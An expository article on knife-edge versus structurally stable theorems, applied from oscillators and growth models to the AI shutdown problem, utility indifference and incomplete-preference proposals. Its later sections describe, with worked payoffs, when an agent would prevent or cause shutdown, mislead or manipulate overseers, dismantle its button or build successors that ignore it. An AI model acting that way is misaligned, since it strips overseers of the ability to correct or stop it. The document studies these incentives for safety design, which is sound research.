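# Knife-edge and structurally stable results in alignment theory

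## What makes a theorem knife-edge or structurally stable?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what their designers and users intend. In mathematical work on alignment, a theorist describes an idealised agent, states premises about its goals, its beliefs or the game it is in, and proves a conclusion, for instance that the agent will let people switch it off. No real system will meet the premises exactly, because engineers measure rewards with error, estimate probabilities from limited data and work with models that leave things out. Anyone who wants to rely on such a theorem therefore needs to know what happens to its conclusion when a premise is slightly wrong.

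A *knife-edge result* is a theorem whose conclusion fails under some arbitrarily small change to a premise. A *structurally stable result* is a theorem whose conclusion holds for every set of premises close enough to the stated one, in a named measure of closeness. "Knife-edge" became a technical term in economics and "structurally stable" in mathematics, both long before there were theorems about AI.

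### Premises as a point in a space

The numerical premises of a theorem can be treated as a point in a space. If a theorem is about a choice between two options worth *a* and *b*, its premises are a point (*a*, *b*) in the plane. The distance between two such points can be measured by the larger of the two differences, so (5, 3) and (5.1, 2.8) are 0.2 apart. A game with eight payoffs is a point in an eight-dimensional space. A *perturbation* is a small change to a premise, which moves the point a short distance. A result is structurally stable if its premises lie inside the region where the conclusion is true, and knife-edge if they lie on the edge of that region. The *margin* is the largest error in a premise that is guaranteed to leave the conclusion true, and it is zero for a knife-edge result.

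Three mathematical terms describe how much of a space a set takes up. A set is *open* if every point in it has some room on all sides that also belongs to the set, as with the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. It is *dense* if every point of the space has members of the set as close to it as one likes. The fractions, for example, are dense in the real numbers. A set has *measure zero* if one can cover it with pieces whose total size is as small as one likes, as with a line in a plane. A point picked at random from a smooth distribution over the plane has probability zero of landing on that line. The fractions are dense and also have measure zero, so a kind of case can be found arbitrarily close to every other case and still have probability zero under a smooth distribution.

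### Rough systems

The systematic study of perturbed premises began with physicists who doubted their own equations. A dynamical system is a rule, usually a differential equation, for how a state changes over time, and its phase portrait is the picture of all the paths, or trajectories, that states follow. According to *From the history of the concept of structural stability* (Mukhin, 2021), celestial mechanics was so successful for two centuries that nobody had cause to ask what would happen if the equations themselves were slightly different, until radio engineering posed new problems. The Soviet physicist Alexander Andronov wanted the oscillations in his models to persist under small changes in "the form itself of the differential equations" (from a passage reprinted in *Structural stability and general relativity*, Cotsakis, 2024).

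In 1937 Andronov and the mathematician Lev Pontryagin made this requirement exact in a short note, without proofs, on what they called rough systems. They took a system in a region of the plane, dx/dt = P(x, y) and dy/dt = Q(x, y), and added to P and Q any functions whose values and first derivatives stay below some small δ. The system is rough if, for every ε, there is a δ small enough that a continuous and reversible rearrangement of the region, moving no point by as much as ε, turns the old trajectories into the new ones. The trajectories may bend, but their overall pattern stays the same. The note also announced a test, which *Structural stability* (Pugh and Peixoto, 2008) sets out. A system is rough exactly when all its equilibria and closed orbits are hyperbolic and no trajectory runs from one saddle point to another. (An equilibrium is hyperbolic if small displacements from it grow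 or shrink exponentially; a saddle attracts along one direction and repels along another.) The name "structurally stable" dates from 1949, when Solomon Lefschetz directed an English translation of a book by Andronov and his colleagues.

The Brazilian mathematician Maurício Peixoto treated every smooth flow on a surface as a point in a space of flows. In 1962 he proved that on a closed orientable surface, such as a sphere or the surface of a doughnut, the structurally stable flows form an open and dense set. Dense means that every flow has structurally stable flows arbitrarily close to it, and open means that all flows sufficiently close to a structurally stable one are also structurally stable. Smale later showed that density fails in higher dimensions.

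Pugh and Peixoto define structural stability for any set with a notion of nearness and a notion of sameness, not just for differential equations. An element is structurally stable if all its near neighbours are the same as it is. For a theorem, the set contains the possible premises, and two premises count as the same if the conclusion is true under both or false under both. Fletcher (2020), in *The Principle of Stability*, similarly calls a property of a model stable if it holds of every model in some neighbourhood of that model.

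### The frictionless oscillator

The standard example is a weight on a spring, x'' + kx' + x = 0, where x is the displacement and k the friction. Write y for the velocity x', so that x' = y and y' = −x − ky, and let V = x² + y², the squared distance from the state of rest. Its rate of change is

2xy + 2y(−x − ky) = −2ky².

At k = 0, V never changes, so every trajectory is a circle and the weight repeats its motion forever. If k is positive, V falls whenever the weight is moving, and the circles become inward spirals. If k is negative, they become outward spirals. The formula in Rand's *Lecture Notes on Nonlinear Vibrations* (2003) for the eigenvalues, the numbers that set rates of growth and decay, gives spirals only while k lies between −2 and 2. Outside that range the weight no longer oscillates. The orbits close only at k = 0, so "the orbits are closed" is a knife-edge result.

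Structural stability concerns changes to the equation, whereas what Rand calls Lyapunov stability concerns changes to the starting state under a fixed equation. A system can have either without the other. The frictionless weight's state of rest is Lyapunov stable, because a nudge moves the weight to a slightly different circle, where it stays close to where it would have been. In the MIT teaching notes *Structural Stability*, Orloff considers the system x' = 6x + 5y, y' = x + 2y, with coefficients measured to within 0.005. Its eigenvalues, 7 and 1, are both positive, so every trajectory runs away from the origin and nearby starting points end up far apart. Errors of 0.005 cannot change the signs of the eigenvalues, so the type of the portrait is certain. If every coefficient may be off by *e*, the determinant can fall from 7 to as low as 7 − 14*e*, and the type stays the same for any *e*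 below 0.5, a hundred times the measurement error.

Orloff also shows that when the margin is zero, the outcome depends on terms the model leaves out. Adding −y³ to the second equation of the frictionless oscillator makes the trajectories spiral in, and adding +y³ makes them spiral out. The usual linear approximation drops both terms because they are so small near the state of rest.

### Unchanged, degraded or collapsed

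A theorem is *structurally stable* if its conclusion stays exactly the same under all small enough perturbations of its premises. *Epistemic Traps* (2026), a paper on strategically misaligned agents, contains an example from alignment theory. Its model compares the true probability of catching a deceptive agent with a critical threshold, and the agent can justify the same set of behaviours to itself at every true probability above that threshold. For example, if the threshold were 0.2 and the true probability 0.3, the set would not change as long as the true probability moved by less than 0.1. This stable conclusion is unwelcome, because raising the true probability further does not make the agent safe. *Epistemic Traps* concludes that safety has to come from the pessimism of the beliefs that the agent is able to form.

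In *graceful degradation*, the theorem's conclusion no longer holds exactly, but its error has a bound that shrinks to zero as the error in the premises does. If the oscillator has friction k = 0.01, the weight returns after one cycle to about 97% of its starting displacement. For small k the shortfall is roughly πk, so it goes to zero with k.

A collapse has no such bound. The claim "the oscillation never dies away" is false at k = 0.01, where the swing halves about every 22 cycles, and equally false at k = 0.0001, where it halves about every 2,200.

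The same small friction thus leaves one claim about the weight approximately true but not another, because the two claims compare different things. Fletcher illustrates this with falling particles. If two of them start with speeds one centimetre per second apart, the gap between them grows by ten centimetres in ten seconds. Over any fixed period, a small enough difference in speed keeps that growth as small as one likes, but over unlimited time any difference makes the gap grow without bound. A statement that a result "survives small errors" is therefore incomplete until it specifies how closeness is measured, for both the premises and the conclusion.

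### Agents, beliefs and games

Most theorems about AI agents use a few ideas from decision theory and game theory. An agent that *maximises expected utility* assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility. It then chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Given a choice between a certain utility of 4 and a half chance of 10 (and otherwise 0), it gambles, because the gamble has an expected utility of 5. It would still gamble at any probability of winning above 0.4, so the margin in probability is 0.1. The agent is *indifferent* when two options have exactly the same expected utility, as they would if the certain option had a utility of 5.

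A *prior* is the probability an agent gives to a claim before seeing some evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability it gives afterwards, calculated by Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent thinks a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and an alarm rings 80% of the time in a faulty machine and 20% of the time in a sound one. When the alarm rings, the agent's probability of a fault should rise from 0.5 to 0.8. If the prior had been 0.51, the posterior would have been about 0.806, which is graceful degradation. But an agent with a prior of exactly zero will never believe in the fault, however many alarms it hears. An agent with a prior of one in a million will think a fault more likely than not after ten independent alarms, since each one multiplies the odds by four. The result that no evidence will change the agent's mind is therefore knife-edge, because it fails if the prior is even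 slightly above zero.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, such that no player would do better by changing only their own strategy. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in a Nash equilibrium if both keep left. If each gets 1 for passing safely and 0 for a collision, every payoff could be off by any amount less than 0.5 and both keeping left would still be an equilibrium.

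### Why equalities are fragile

The pattern in these examples comes down to two lines:

- If *a* = *b*, the agent is indifferent. Raise *a* by 0.001 and it is not.
- If *a* = 5 and *b* = 3, the agent picks *a*. Change both by anything less than 1 and it still does.

The pairs (*a*, *b*) with *a* > *b* form an open region of the plane, so the inequality still holds after any small enough change to *a* and *b*. The pairs with *a* = *b* form a line, which has measure zero, and an arbitrarily small change can break the equality at any point on it. Where *a* = *b*, an arbitrarily small change can also break the weak inequality *a* ≥ *b*.

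This is only a tendency. A strict inequality guarantees a positive margin, but not a useful one. If *a* exceeds *b* by a billionth, the theorem is structurally stable but too fragile to rely on in practice. An equality, meanwhile, is harmless if no allowed perturbation can break it. Pugh and Peixoto give the example of the steady rotation of a sphere, which is structurally stable among flows that preserve area but not among flows in general. Similarly, zero-sum games have measure zero among all games because the players' payoffs must cancel exactly. Yet *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria in ‘Almost All’* (2020) proves that, for games with continuous choices, the equilibria are robust to smooth perturbations that keep the game zero-sum. How reassuring this is depends on whether real perturbations do keep the game zero-sum. The rules of poker make the chips won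 equal the chips lost, but two firms competing for customers are at best in a roughly zero-sum game.

### False premises and fragile conclusions

"All theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true", the economist Robert Solow wrote in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* in 1956. A result is knife-edge if its conclusion fails when an assumption is slightly false. A false assumption alone isn't enough, since that would make every result in applied mathematics knife-edge. For example, every real spring has some friction, so a theorist who assumes that the friction coefficient k is 0 will wrongly conclude that the spring oscillates forever. But if k is really 0.01, the same assumption gives the length of one cycle to within about one part in 80,000. We therefore have to test each premise together with a particular conclusion, as Pierre Duhem had already urged for deductions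 in physics.

Solow was criticizing a model of economic growth that he attributed to Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, and his description of it gave "knife-edge" its technical sense. In that model, producing a unit of output takes a fixed amount of capital, say 4 units, and people save a fixed share of output, say 12%. Capital then grows at 0.12/4, or 3% a year. If the labour force also grows at 3%, growth is balanced. If it grows at 3.1%, unemployment keeps rising, and if it grows at 2.9%, machines stand idle. Solow kept the other assumptions but let firms substitute labour for capital. In his standard example, capital per unit of output then settles at the savings share divided by the growth rate of labour, so a rise in labour growth from 3% to 3.1% only lowers it from 4 to about 3.87. Capital and labour still end up growing at the same rate, but this now follows from the model, whereas before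 the modeller had to assume it.

Halsmayer and Hoover (2013), in *Solow's Harrod*, accept Solow's arithmetic but dispute that the model he criticised was Harrod's. They argue that Harrod was writing about medium-run fluctuations and never assumed fixed proportions between capital and labour. If they are right, Solow showed that his own reconstruction was fragile, and other critics could make the same mistake when they formalise a theorist's informal argument and then perturb the formal version.

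## Does an AI made exactly indifferent to shutdown stay safe if the balance is slightly off?

An agent that maximises expected utility usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can achieve more of its goal if it keeps running. One proposed remedy is *utility indifference*, which adjusts the agent's utility function so that its expected utility is exactly the same whether or not someone presses its shutdown button. An exact equality is probably fragile, but how fragile depends on how much utility the agent would lose by interfering with the button.

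### A three-step model

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study the problem in a model with three steps. The agent takes an action. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally the agent takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The programmers have written one utility function for normal operation, which may contain mistakes (hence the button), and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent

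- shuts down when someone presses the button,
- has no reason to prevent a press,
- has no reason to cause one,
- builds only successors that also obey the button, and
- otherwise pursues the normal utility.

The simplest combination gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button. If someone does, the agent gets a payoff *c* for shutting down and a lower one for carrying on. It therefore always shuts down after a press, so any problem comes from its first action. Theorem 1 shows that if *c* is below some threshold, the agent prefers an action that makes a press less likely to leaving the button alone, even though that action lowers its normal utility. Theorem 2 shows that if *c* is above another threshold, the agent will give up normal utility to make a press more likely. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might deliberately cause harm to get its programmers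 to press the button.

### The window of safe payoffs

The two thresholds can be calculated from the formula in the proof of Theorem 1. Suppose normal operation is worth 100 and the button stays unpressed with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can raise that probability to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1, and either manipulation reduces the value of normal operation by 4, to 96. Its expected utilities are then

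- leave alone: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5*c*
- prevent: 0.9 × 96 + 0.1*c*
- cause: 0.1 × 96 + 0.9*c*

The agent prevents shutdown when the payoff *c* is below 91, causes it when *c* is above 101, and leaves the button alone when *c* is in between.

| Payoff *c* | Leave alone | Prevent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 95 | 95.4 | 90.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| 102 | 101 | 96.6 | 101.4 |

In general, each edge of the window is *mq*/*d* away from 100, where *m* is the agent's loss from the manipulation, *q* is the probability that the button stays unpressed afterwards, and *d* is the change the manipulation makes to that probability. The window is lopsided because the agent takes the loss only if the button stays unpressed, which happens 90% of the time after it tries to prevent a press and 10% of the time after it tries to cause one.

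Both distances are proportional to the cost. If manipulation costs 0.04 instead of 4, the window shrinks to between 99.91 and 100.01. If it costs nothing, only a payoff of exactly 100 is safe. Soares and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, where they say that a payoff near the balanced value may be good enough while the cost of manipulation is high, but that it has to get closer as the cost falls.

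A designer who knew that every manipulation would lower the agent's utility by 4 could choose a payoff of 96, in the middle of the window, with a margin of 5 on each side. But if the agent found a manipulation that lowered its utility by only 0.04, 96 would be far outside the window. When several manipulations are available, a payoff is safe only if it lies in all their windows. A more capable agent will presumably find more ways to influence whether the button is pressed, including some that barely lower its utility, such as a misleading sentence to an overseer, so the margin is likely to be smallest for the agents that most need a shutdown button.

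### The correction term

A fixed payoff has a further problem. If the agent wins a lottery, normal operation becomes worth much more than 100 and the agent has a reason to protect itself from shutdown. Soares and colleagues therefore use a version of a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, in which the compensation changes with the agent's situation. Let N(*a*) be the normal utility the agent expects after first action *a* if nobody presses the button, and S(*a*) the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does. After a press, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus a correction

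f(*a*) = N(*a*) − S(*a*).

The correction adds the N term, to make up for what the agent loses by shutting down, and subtracts the S term, to remove what it would gain. If normal operation is worth 100 and shutting down is worth 1, the correction is 99 when the agent leaves the shutdown button alone. If the agent's manipulation reduces the value of normal operation to 96, the correction is 95.

The agent expects N(*a*) if the button isn't pressed and S(*a*) + N(*a*) − S(*a*), which is also N(*a*), if it is. Its overall expectation is therefore N(*a*) however likely a press is, so it always prefers the first action with the higher N (Theorem 4) and won't accept even a small loss in N to change the probability of a press. It also still shuts down when told to (Theorem 3), because f depends only on the first action and can't affect the choice of the second.

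Now suppose f is wrong by a constant amount *e*. The agent's expectation becomes

N(*a*) + *e* × (probability of a press after *a*).

The agent now gains from a manipulation that lowers its utility by *m* and shifts the probability of a press by *d* whenever the size of *e* exceeds *m*/*d*. It prevents presses if *e* is negative and causes them if *e* is positive. If the manipulation lowers utility by 4 and shifts the probability by 0.4, the agent gains from it only when the size of *e* exceeds 10. If it lowers utility by 0.04 for the same shift, the threshold is 0.1.

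Whether Theorem 4 is knife-edge depends on how one states its conclusion. The claim that the agent will give up no normal utility to influence the button fails for every nonzero *e*, since some conceivable manipulation would sacrifice little enough to be worthwhile. The claim that a particular agent, with its particular options, leaves the button alone is structurally stable if every manipulation open to it would lower its normal utility. The result also degrades somewhat gracefully, because the agent never gives up more than |*e*| of normal utility to influence the button. That bound is little comfort, though, since the programmers installed the button because they did not trust the normal utility. A manipulation that lowers it by only 0.01 can still leave them without a working button.

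The designers could get the correction wrong because it depends on expectations that, as Soares and colleagues note, they may not know when they build the agent. In a longer interaction, the correction also needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. The expectations must be the agent's own. If the agent thinks normal operation is worth 101 and the designers base the correction on their own estimate of 100, *e* is −1. Errors may also differ from one action to the next. If each correction can be off by up to some amount in either direction, the margin in the example falls from 10 to about 2.9 (4 divided by 1.4), because the correction for a press may be too large when the agent caused it and too small when the agent left the button alone.

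### Games that a trivial amount decides

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs two games that differ only in whether interfering with shutdown slightly lowers or slightly raises the AI's reward. In both, an AI is learning what a human wants, and there is a 10% chance that its reward function is faulty. The programmers have hard-coded it to shut down if the human tells it to in a particular state, but it can choose a route that avoids that state. Shutting down in that state gives it as much reward as it would have expected from carrying on.

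In one game, avoiding the state where the human can shut it down slightly reduces the AI's reward. A faulty AI enters the state, the human shuts it down, and the human can achieve a positive expected reward. In the other game, avoiding the state slightly increases the AI's reward, so a faulty AI avoids it. The human then loses 50 in 5% of cases, an expected loss of 2.5, and no instructions from the human can make the expected reward positive. Carey thinks a small gain from avoiding the state is as realistic as a small penalty, since an AI might find another use for the button's hardware, and he calls this form of indifference brittle.

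A benefit is a negative cost, so Theorem 4 gives the same result even when the correction is perfect. If dismantling the button raises N from 100 to 100.01, the agent dismantles it. Indifference removes the agent's interest in whether the button is pressed, but it doesn't stop the agent from dismantling the button for some other reason.

Carey also considers giving the AI a reward for shutdown equal to what it would expect from avoiding shutdown, and updating this reward so that the AI is always exactly indifferent. The AI then often has no preferred action, so the theory doesn't determine what it will do. A rule could make the AI defer to the human whenever it is indifferent. But it would be indifferent whenever it could shut down or affect the chance of shutdown, so it would defer constantly, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy. Carey leaves this problem unresolved.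 The rule would also cover only exact ties, so an error of 0.001 in the reward would stop it from applying.

### Failures that a perfect balance does not prevent

Soares and colleagues also found problems that arise even when the balance is exact. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery, and software that obeys the shutdown button yields 0.01 less normal utility than software that ignores it. The agent will write the software that ignores the button, even if that software is a million units worse by the shutdown utility. Theorem 6 states this generally: the agent will not give up any normal utility, however little, to preserve shutdown behaviour in the systems it builds, however much is at stake if someone presses the button. This happens because of the penalty term in f. When S(*a*) falls by a million, the correction rises by a million, so the agent loses nothing.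 A constant error in f doesn't change the agent's choice, because the button is equally likely to be pressed with both kinds of software and the error cancels out.

Another problem arises because the agent evaluates its first action as if nobody were going to press the button. In an example from the same paper, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so N is 10 and the agent builds the arm. The philosopher David Lewis called this kind of reasoning "managing the news". The agent would build the arm even if doing so reduced its payoff by up to 5. If nobody else is likely to press the button, f would have to be too low by more than 10, the full value of heads, before the agent stopped building the arm. This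 failure therefore withstands much larger errors in f than the indifference that produces it.

The same agent makes terrible bets. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* describes one that wants paperclips and accepts a bet that creates one paperclip if the button stays unpressed and destroys a million if someone presses it, however likely a press is. The post then argues that no adjustment to the utility function could fix this. It sets out two conditions, each of which sounds reasonable:

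- *Sane pure bets*: if two actions make an event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- *Weak indifference*: if one action is better than another when the event happens and also better when it doesn't, the agent prefers it.

The proof uses a story about two countries at war. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is good at persuading kings to surrender, so whichever country he visits has only a 10% chance of winning. He also charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. That bet has an expected value of 0.8 after the fee, while a bet on the country he visits is worth only 0.1, so sane betting requires the agent to prefer the bet against. But sending the same bet to the other country avoids the fee, so it pays 0.1 more whichever side wins, and weak indifference requires the agent to prefer sending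 it there. Applying the two conditions in turn leads through all four options and back to the first, so the agent's preferences are circular.

This impossibility result holds even if each payoff is off by any amount less than 0.05. It does rely on one equality, since the condition on bets applies only if both bets leave the odds of victory exactly the same. Exploiting that equality is a weak way to avoid the result, however, because it would require an agent that bet sensibly when two probabilities differed slightly and foolishly when they were equal, or the reverse.

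### Tipping the balance on purpose

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) develops several ways of making an agent indifferent to an event. Its example is a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Half of the guests are under age, and humans check only 1% of all guests. The robot gives everyone a wristband because that earns it 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.5 for giving them only to guests who look old enough.

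One solution is to make the drinks reward depend on whether the guest *would* have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot can't change the answer, so it no longer has a reason to cheat. Another is to count the drinks reward only for guests whom a human checked, since the robot can't influence who gets checked. Both methods rely on events whose probability the agent can't change, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call *unriggable*. This is again an exact condition, but a small violation creates only a small incentive to manipulate the event. If an agent can shift the event's probability by 0.01, and the two possible rewards differ by 10, it gains at most 0.1. As with the shutdown button, the agent will take that gain if manipulating the event reduces its reward by less than the gain.

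A third method applies to an agent that must switch rewards partway through. At the switch, it receives a correction equal to what it expected from the old reward minus what it now expects from the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent then pursues the old reward optimally before the switch and the new one optimally afterwards. But they say the correction "isn't stable", because the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less of the new reward's expected value, such as a fraction 1 − ε of it. They expect that the agent would probably still behave as intended, but they don't prove this.

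The same change would help in the heavy machinery example. If f subtracted all but one ten-millionth of the shutdown utility, and the chance of a press were 0.5, software that ignored the button would lower the agent's expected utility by 0.05. That is more than the 0.01 the agent would gain from it, so the agent would write software that obeyed. Theorem 6 is therefore fragile too, and here the fragility helps the designers. However, the agent would now have a small stake in whether someone pressed the button, which the correction was meant to eliminate. Soares and colleagues noticed this tension between preserving shutdown behaviour and otherwise maximising normal utility, and it is unclear how much of one a designer should trade for the other.

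Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also tips the balance deliberately. He first gives the agent a way to refuse corrections for free, so that it has no reason to go to any trouble to block them. He then rewards each action according to what it would have been worth under the original goal if the agent had refused corrections, and adds a bonus δ if it actually accepts them. The agent considers only this immediate reward. In Hudson's example, an agent on a grid is heading for a target and must cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. It could first make a detour to disable the requests. If the direct route is worth 10, the detour costs 2 and the bonus is 1, the agent's options are worth

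- direct route, accepting shutdown: 11
- direct route, refusing: 10
- detour, accepting: 9
- detour, refusing: 8

The best option leads by 1, so it stays best if each value is off by less than 0.5. Raising the bonus to 3 increases the lead to 2, but raising it further doesn't increase the lead, because the runner-up is then the detour with acceptance, and the lead is the value lost by taking the detour.

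Hudson proves that his method works for any goal that does not include its own survival as an end in itself, and that under a further condition it does not reduce performance. In his gridworld tests, agents given standard training resisted correction, while agents trained on the transformed goals did not. He acknowledges in a footnote that nothing strictly discourages an action that blocks updates at no loss to the agent. His method therefore depends on such a loss, as before, and engineers must make sure that disrupting the update channel always causes one. Hudson's agent would still avoid the button state in Carey's second game, where doing so brings a small gain, because its reward ranks routes as the original goal would if the agent could refuse shutdown.

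### What indifference leaves out

An agent that doesn't care about the button may still fail to keep its overseers informed. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a stricter standard with three conditions. The agent must shut down on request. It must ensure that the human is *vigilant*, meaning they ask for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for them. It must also be possible to shut the agent down without doing harm. The paper proves that an agent meeting all three conditions leaves the human no worse off, in expectation, than under a neutral baseline.

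Utility indifference meets a weaker version of this standard, and only under strong assumptions. One is that every policy that does best when nobody requests shutdown also keeps the human vigilant, which assumes the most important property. Another is that the agent will still be able to obey later, whatever it does first, which rules out the problem with the machinery software.

Carey and Everitt also examine *causal indifference*, proposed by Jessica Taylor. The agent evaluates its plans in two imagined worlds, one where it receives a shutdown request and one where it doesn't, and ignores any effect its actions have on which world it is in. It therefore prepares for both, and has a reason to build successors that obey. It also doesn't need a precise balance, because adding a constant to the shutdown reward raises every plan's score by the same amount. An error that would ruin utility indifference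 thus leaves the agent's choice unchanged. However, Arbital's *Utility indifference* reports a suspicion that such an agent could misbehave because it ignores real correlations between the button and the rest of the world.

Neither kind of indifference guarantees vigilance. In a counterexample by Carey and Everitt, a human is equally likely to want the agent on or off, and the agent can manipulate them into not asking for shutdown when they want it. As in Carey's earlier games, an arbitrarily small incentive determines what the agent does, and both kinds of agent manipulate the human if doing so adds any reward. They then obey every instruction they receive, but the human's expected utility is −1/4, worse than if the agent had shut down.

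The stricter standard also depends on an exact premise, that the human is vigilant with probability one. Carey and Everitt show that if there is any chance of a lapse, some human utility function makes the expected outcome arbitrarily bad. They do this by making the penalty for a missed shutdown as large as necessary. If losses are bounded, the guarantee weakens only gradually as the chance of a lapse grows. For example, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a lapse and a maximum loss of 4, the expected loss is at most 0.004. Carey and Everitt leave it to future work to determine when existing methods come close enough to vigilance to be safe in practice.

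### Priority instead of balance

According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Benavoli and colleagues have proved that a designer cannot replace this delicate balance with a penalty large enough to rule out disobedience in every case, because on an ordinary utility scale the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. They instead give the stop command *lexical priority*, so the agent considers its other objectives only to choose between options that obey equally well. The agent in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly maximises its task utility only after satisfying four safety objectives.

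Giving shutdown lexical priority removes the need to balance it against the task, but the task then affects the agent's choice only when options are exactly tied on shutdown. If the agent ranks its options by the probability that the switch will work, ties will be rare, and a one-in-a-billion improvement in that probability will outweigh any amount of useful work. Soares and colleagues anticipated this when they warned against preserving shutdown behaviour "at all costs", since an agent might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Shutdown objectives that take only a few values, such as whether the switch is intact or broken, produce more ties and leave more room for the task.

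Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the proposed technical solutions carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and that we need to know more about how much agents resist shutdown before deciding whether to accept that loss. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as a still unsolved problem. It also mentions the philosopher Elliott Thornley's alternative of giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it has no preference between a shorter and a longer run and there is no balance to maintain.

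## Can an agent lack a preference about shutdown without being balanced on a point?

Thornley calls exact indifference to shutdown a knife edge, because any change to either outcome breaks the tie. Suppose an agent whose job is to discover facts is indifferent between a short run with 3 discoveries and a long run with 5. If the long run improves to 6 discoveries, the agent prefers it and has a reason to resist shutdown. If the short run improves to 4 instead, the agent has a reason to seek shutdown.

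This argument assumes that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options it ranks one at least as high as the other. Such an agent lacks a preference between two options only if it ranks them exactly equally. An agent with *incomplete* preferences can also have a *preference gap*, a lack of preference that persists when one of the options gets slightly better or worse.

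### Three theorems about shutdown

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about agents that can interfere with their shutdown button. The First Theorem is about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where its choice affects only the probability of a press. If the agent prefers that the button stay unpressed, it reliably tries to prevent a press. If it prefers a press, it reliably tries to cause one. The theorem assumes that

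- the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available,
- it plans ahead by predicting its own next choice,
- it does not care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button,
- it does not mind shifts of probability between options it is indifferent between,
- its preferences are transitive (if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z), and
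- it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative.

Manipulation is free in this setting, so even a very slight preference determines what the agent does.

The Second Theorem shows how often such preferences arise. It keeps the first and fifth assumptions and adds completeness, which means that if an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y, and anything it ranks below X it also ranks below Y. Suppose the fact-finding agent may discover from 0 to 5 facts in a short run and from 0 to 5 in a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to manipulate the button.

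The Third Theorem again assumes completeness, along with some patience, meaning that the agent will sometimes accept less now to get more later. Such an agent will sometimes sacrifice part of its goal early on to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button later. For example, suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and a step without discoveries just before shutdown makes no difference to it. It will then give up the 50 facts to avoid shutdown at the second step and discover 101. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

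Thorstad objects that the First Theorem leaves out requests to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. If a human can make a request before the agent acts, an agent that respects human wishes may care whether it has defied that request, which breaks the theorem's third assumption. The request is also evidence that carrying on would end badly. Thornley had considered training an agent to dislike manipulating the button. He doubts that anyone could be confident that the dislike would cover every method, such as building a decoy button, or that it would outweigh an unusually good opportunity. Thorstad answers that this training matters only if the agent would otherwise ignore emphatic warnings of catastrophe. They disagree about how much concern for human wishes ordinary training produces, which the theorems can't settle.

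### The sweetening test

Slightly improving, or "sweetening," one option distinguishes indifference from a preference gap. If the agent now prefers the improved option, it was indifferent, and if it still has no preference, it has a gap.

Thornley illustrates this with ice cream. Someone chooses at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function can represent these choices, because it would have to give pistachio the same utility as both plain mint and mint with chips, but give mint with chips a higher utility than plain mint.

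A gap like the one between mint and pistachio has a positive margin, since it survives small changes to either flavour. But the margin is limited. Thornley says he would choose the pistachio if the shop put raisins in the mint. For shutdown, he wants a gap that no improvement can close.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in an agent's run, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST):

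- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. An agent that satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) and wants paperclips always chooses a long trajectory with 6 paperclips over a long one with 5, but it chooses at random between either of them and a short one with 3.

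If the long trajectory offered 6 million paperclips, the agent would still choose at random. Improving a trajectory without changing its length leaves the two trajectories different in length, so the second condition applies however large the improvement is. The margin for changes in the options' value is therefore infinite. Under utility indifference, by contrast, the correction has to change whenever the value of carrying on does.

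In practice an agent usually chooses between *lotteries*, which give probabilities to several trajectories, rather than between trajectories that are certain. Thornley argues that a competent agent never gives any trajectory length a probability of exactly zero, since it could then never learn that it was wrong. For example, someone might still shut it down after it had disabled the button. Allowing and resisting shutdown therefore lead to the same possible lengths with different probabilities. Thornley uses this to answer the worry that a POST agent would see them as a short and a long trajectory and resist half the time. The premise that every length has a probability above zero is a strict inequality, so it is structurally stable, but the margin may be tiny.

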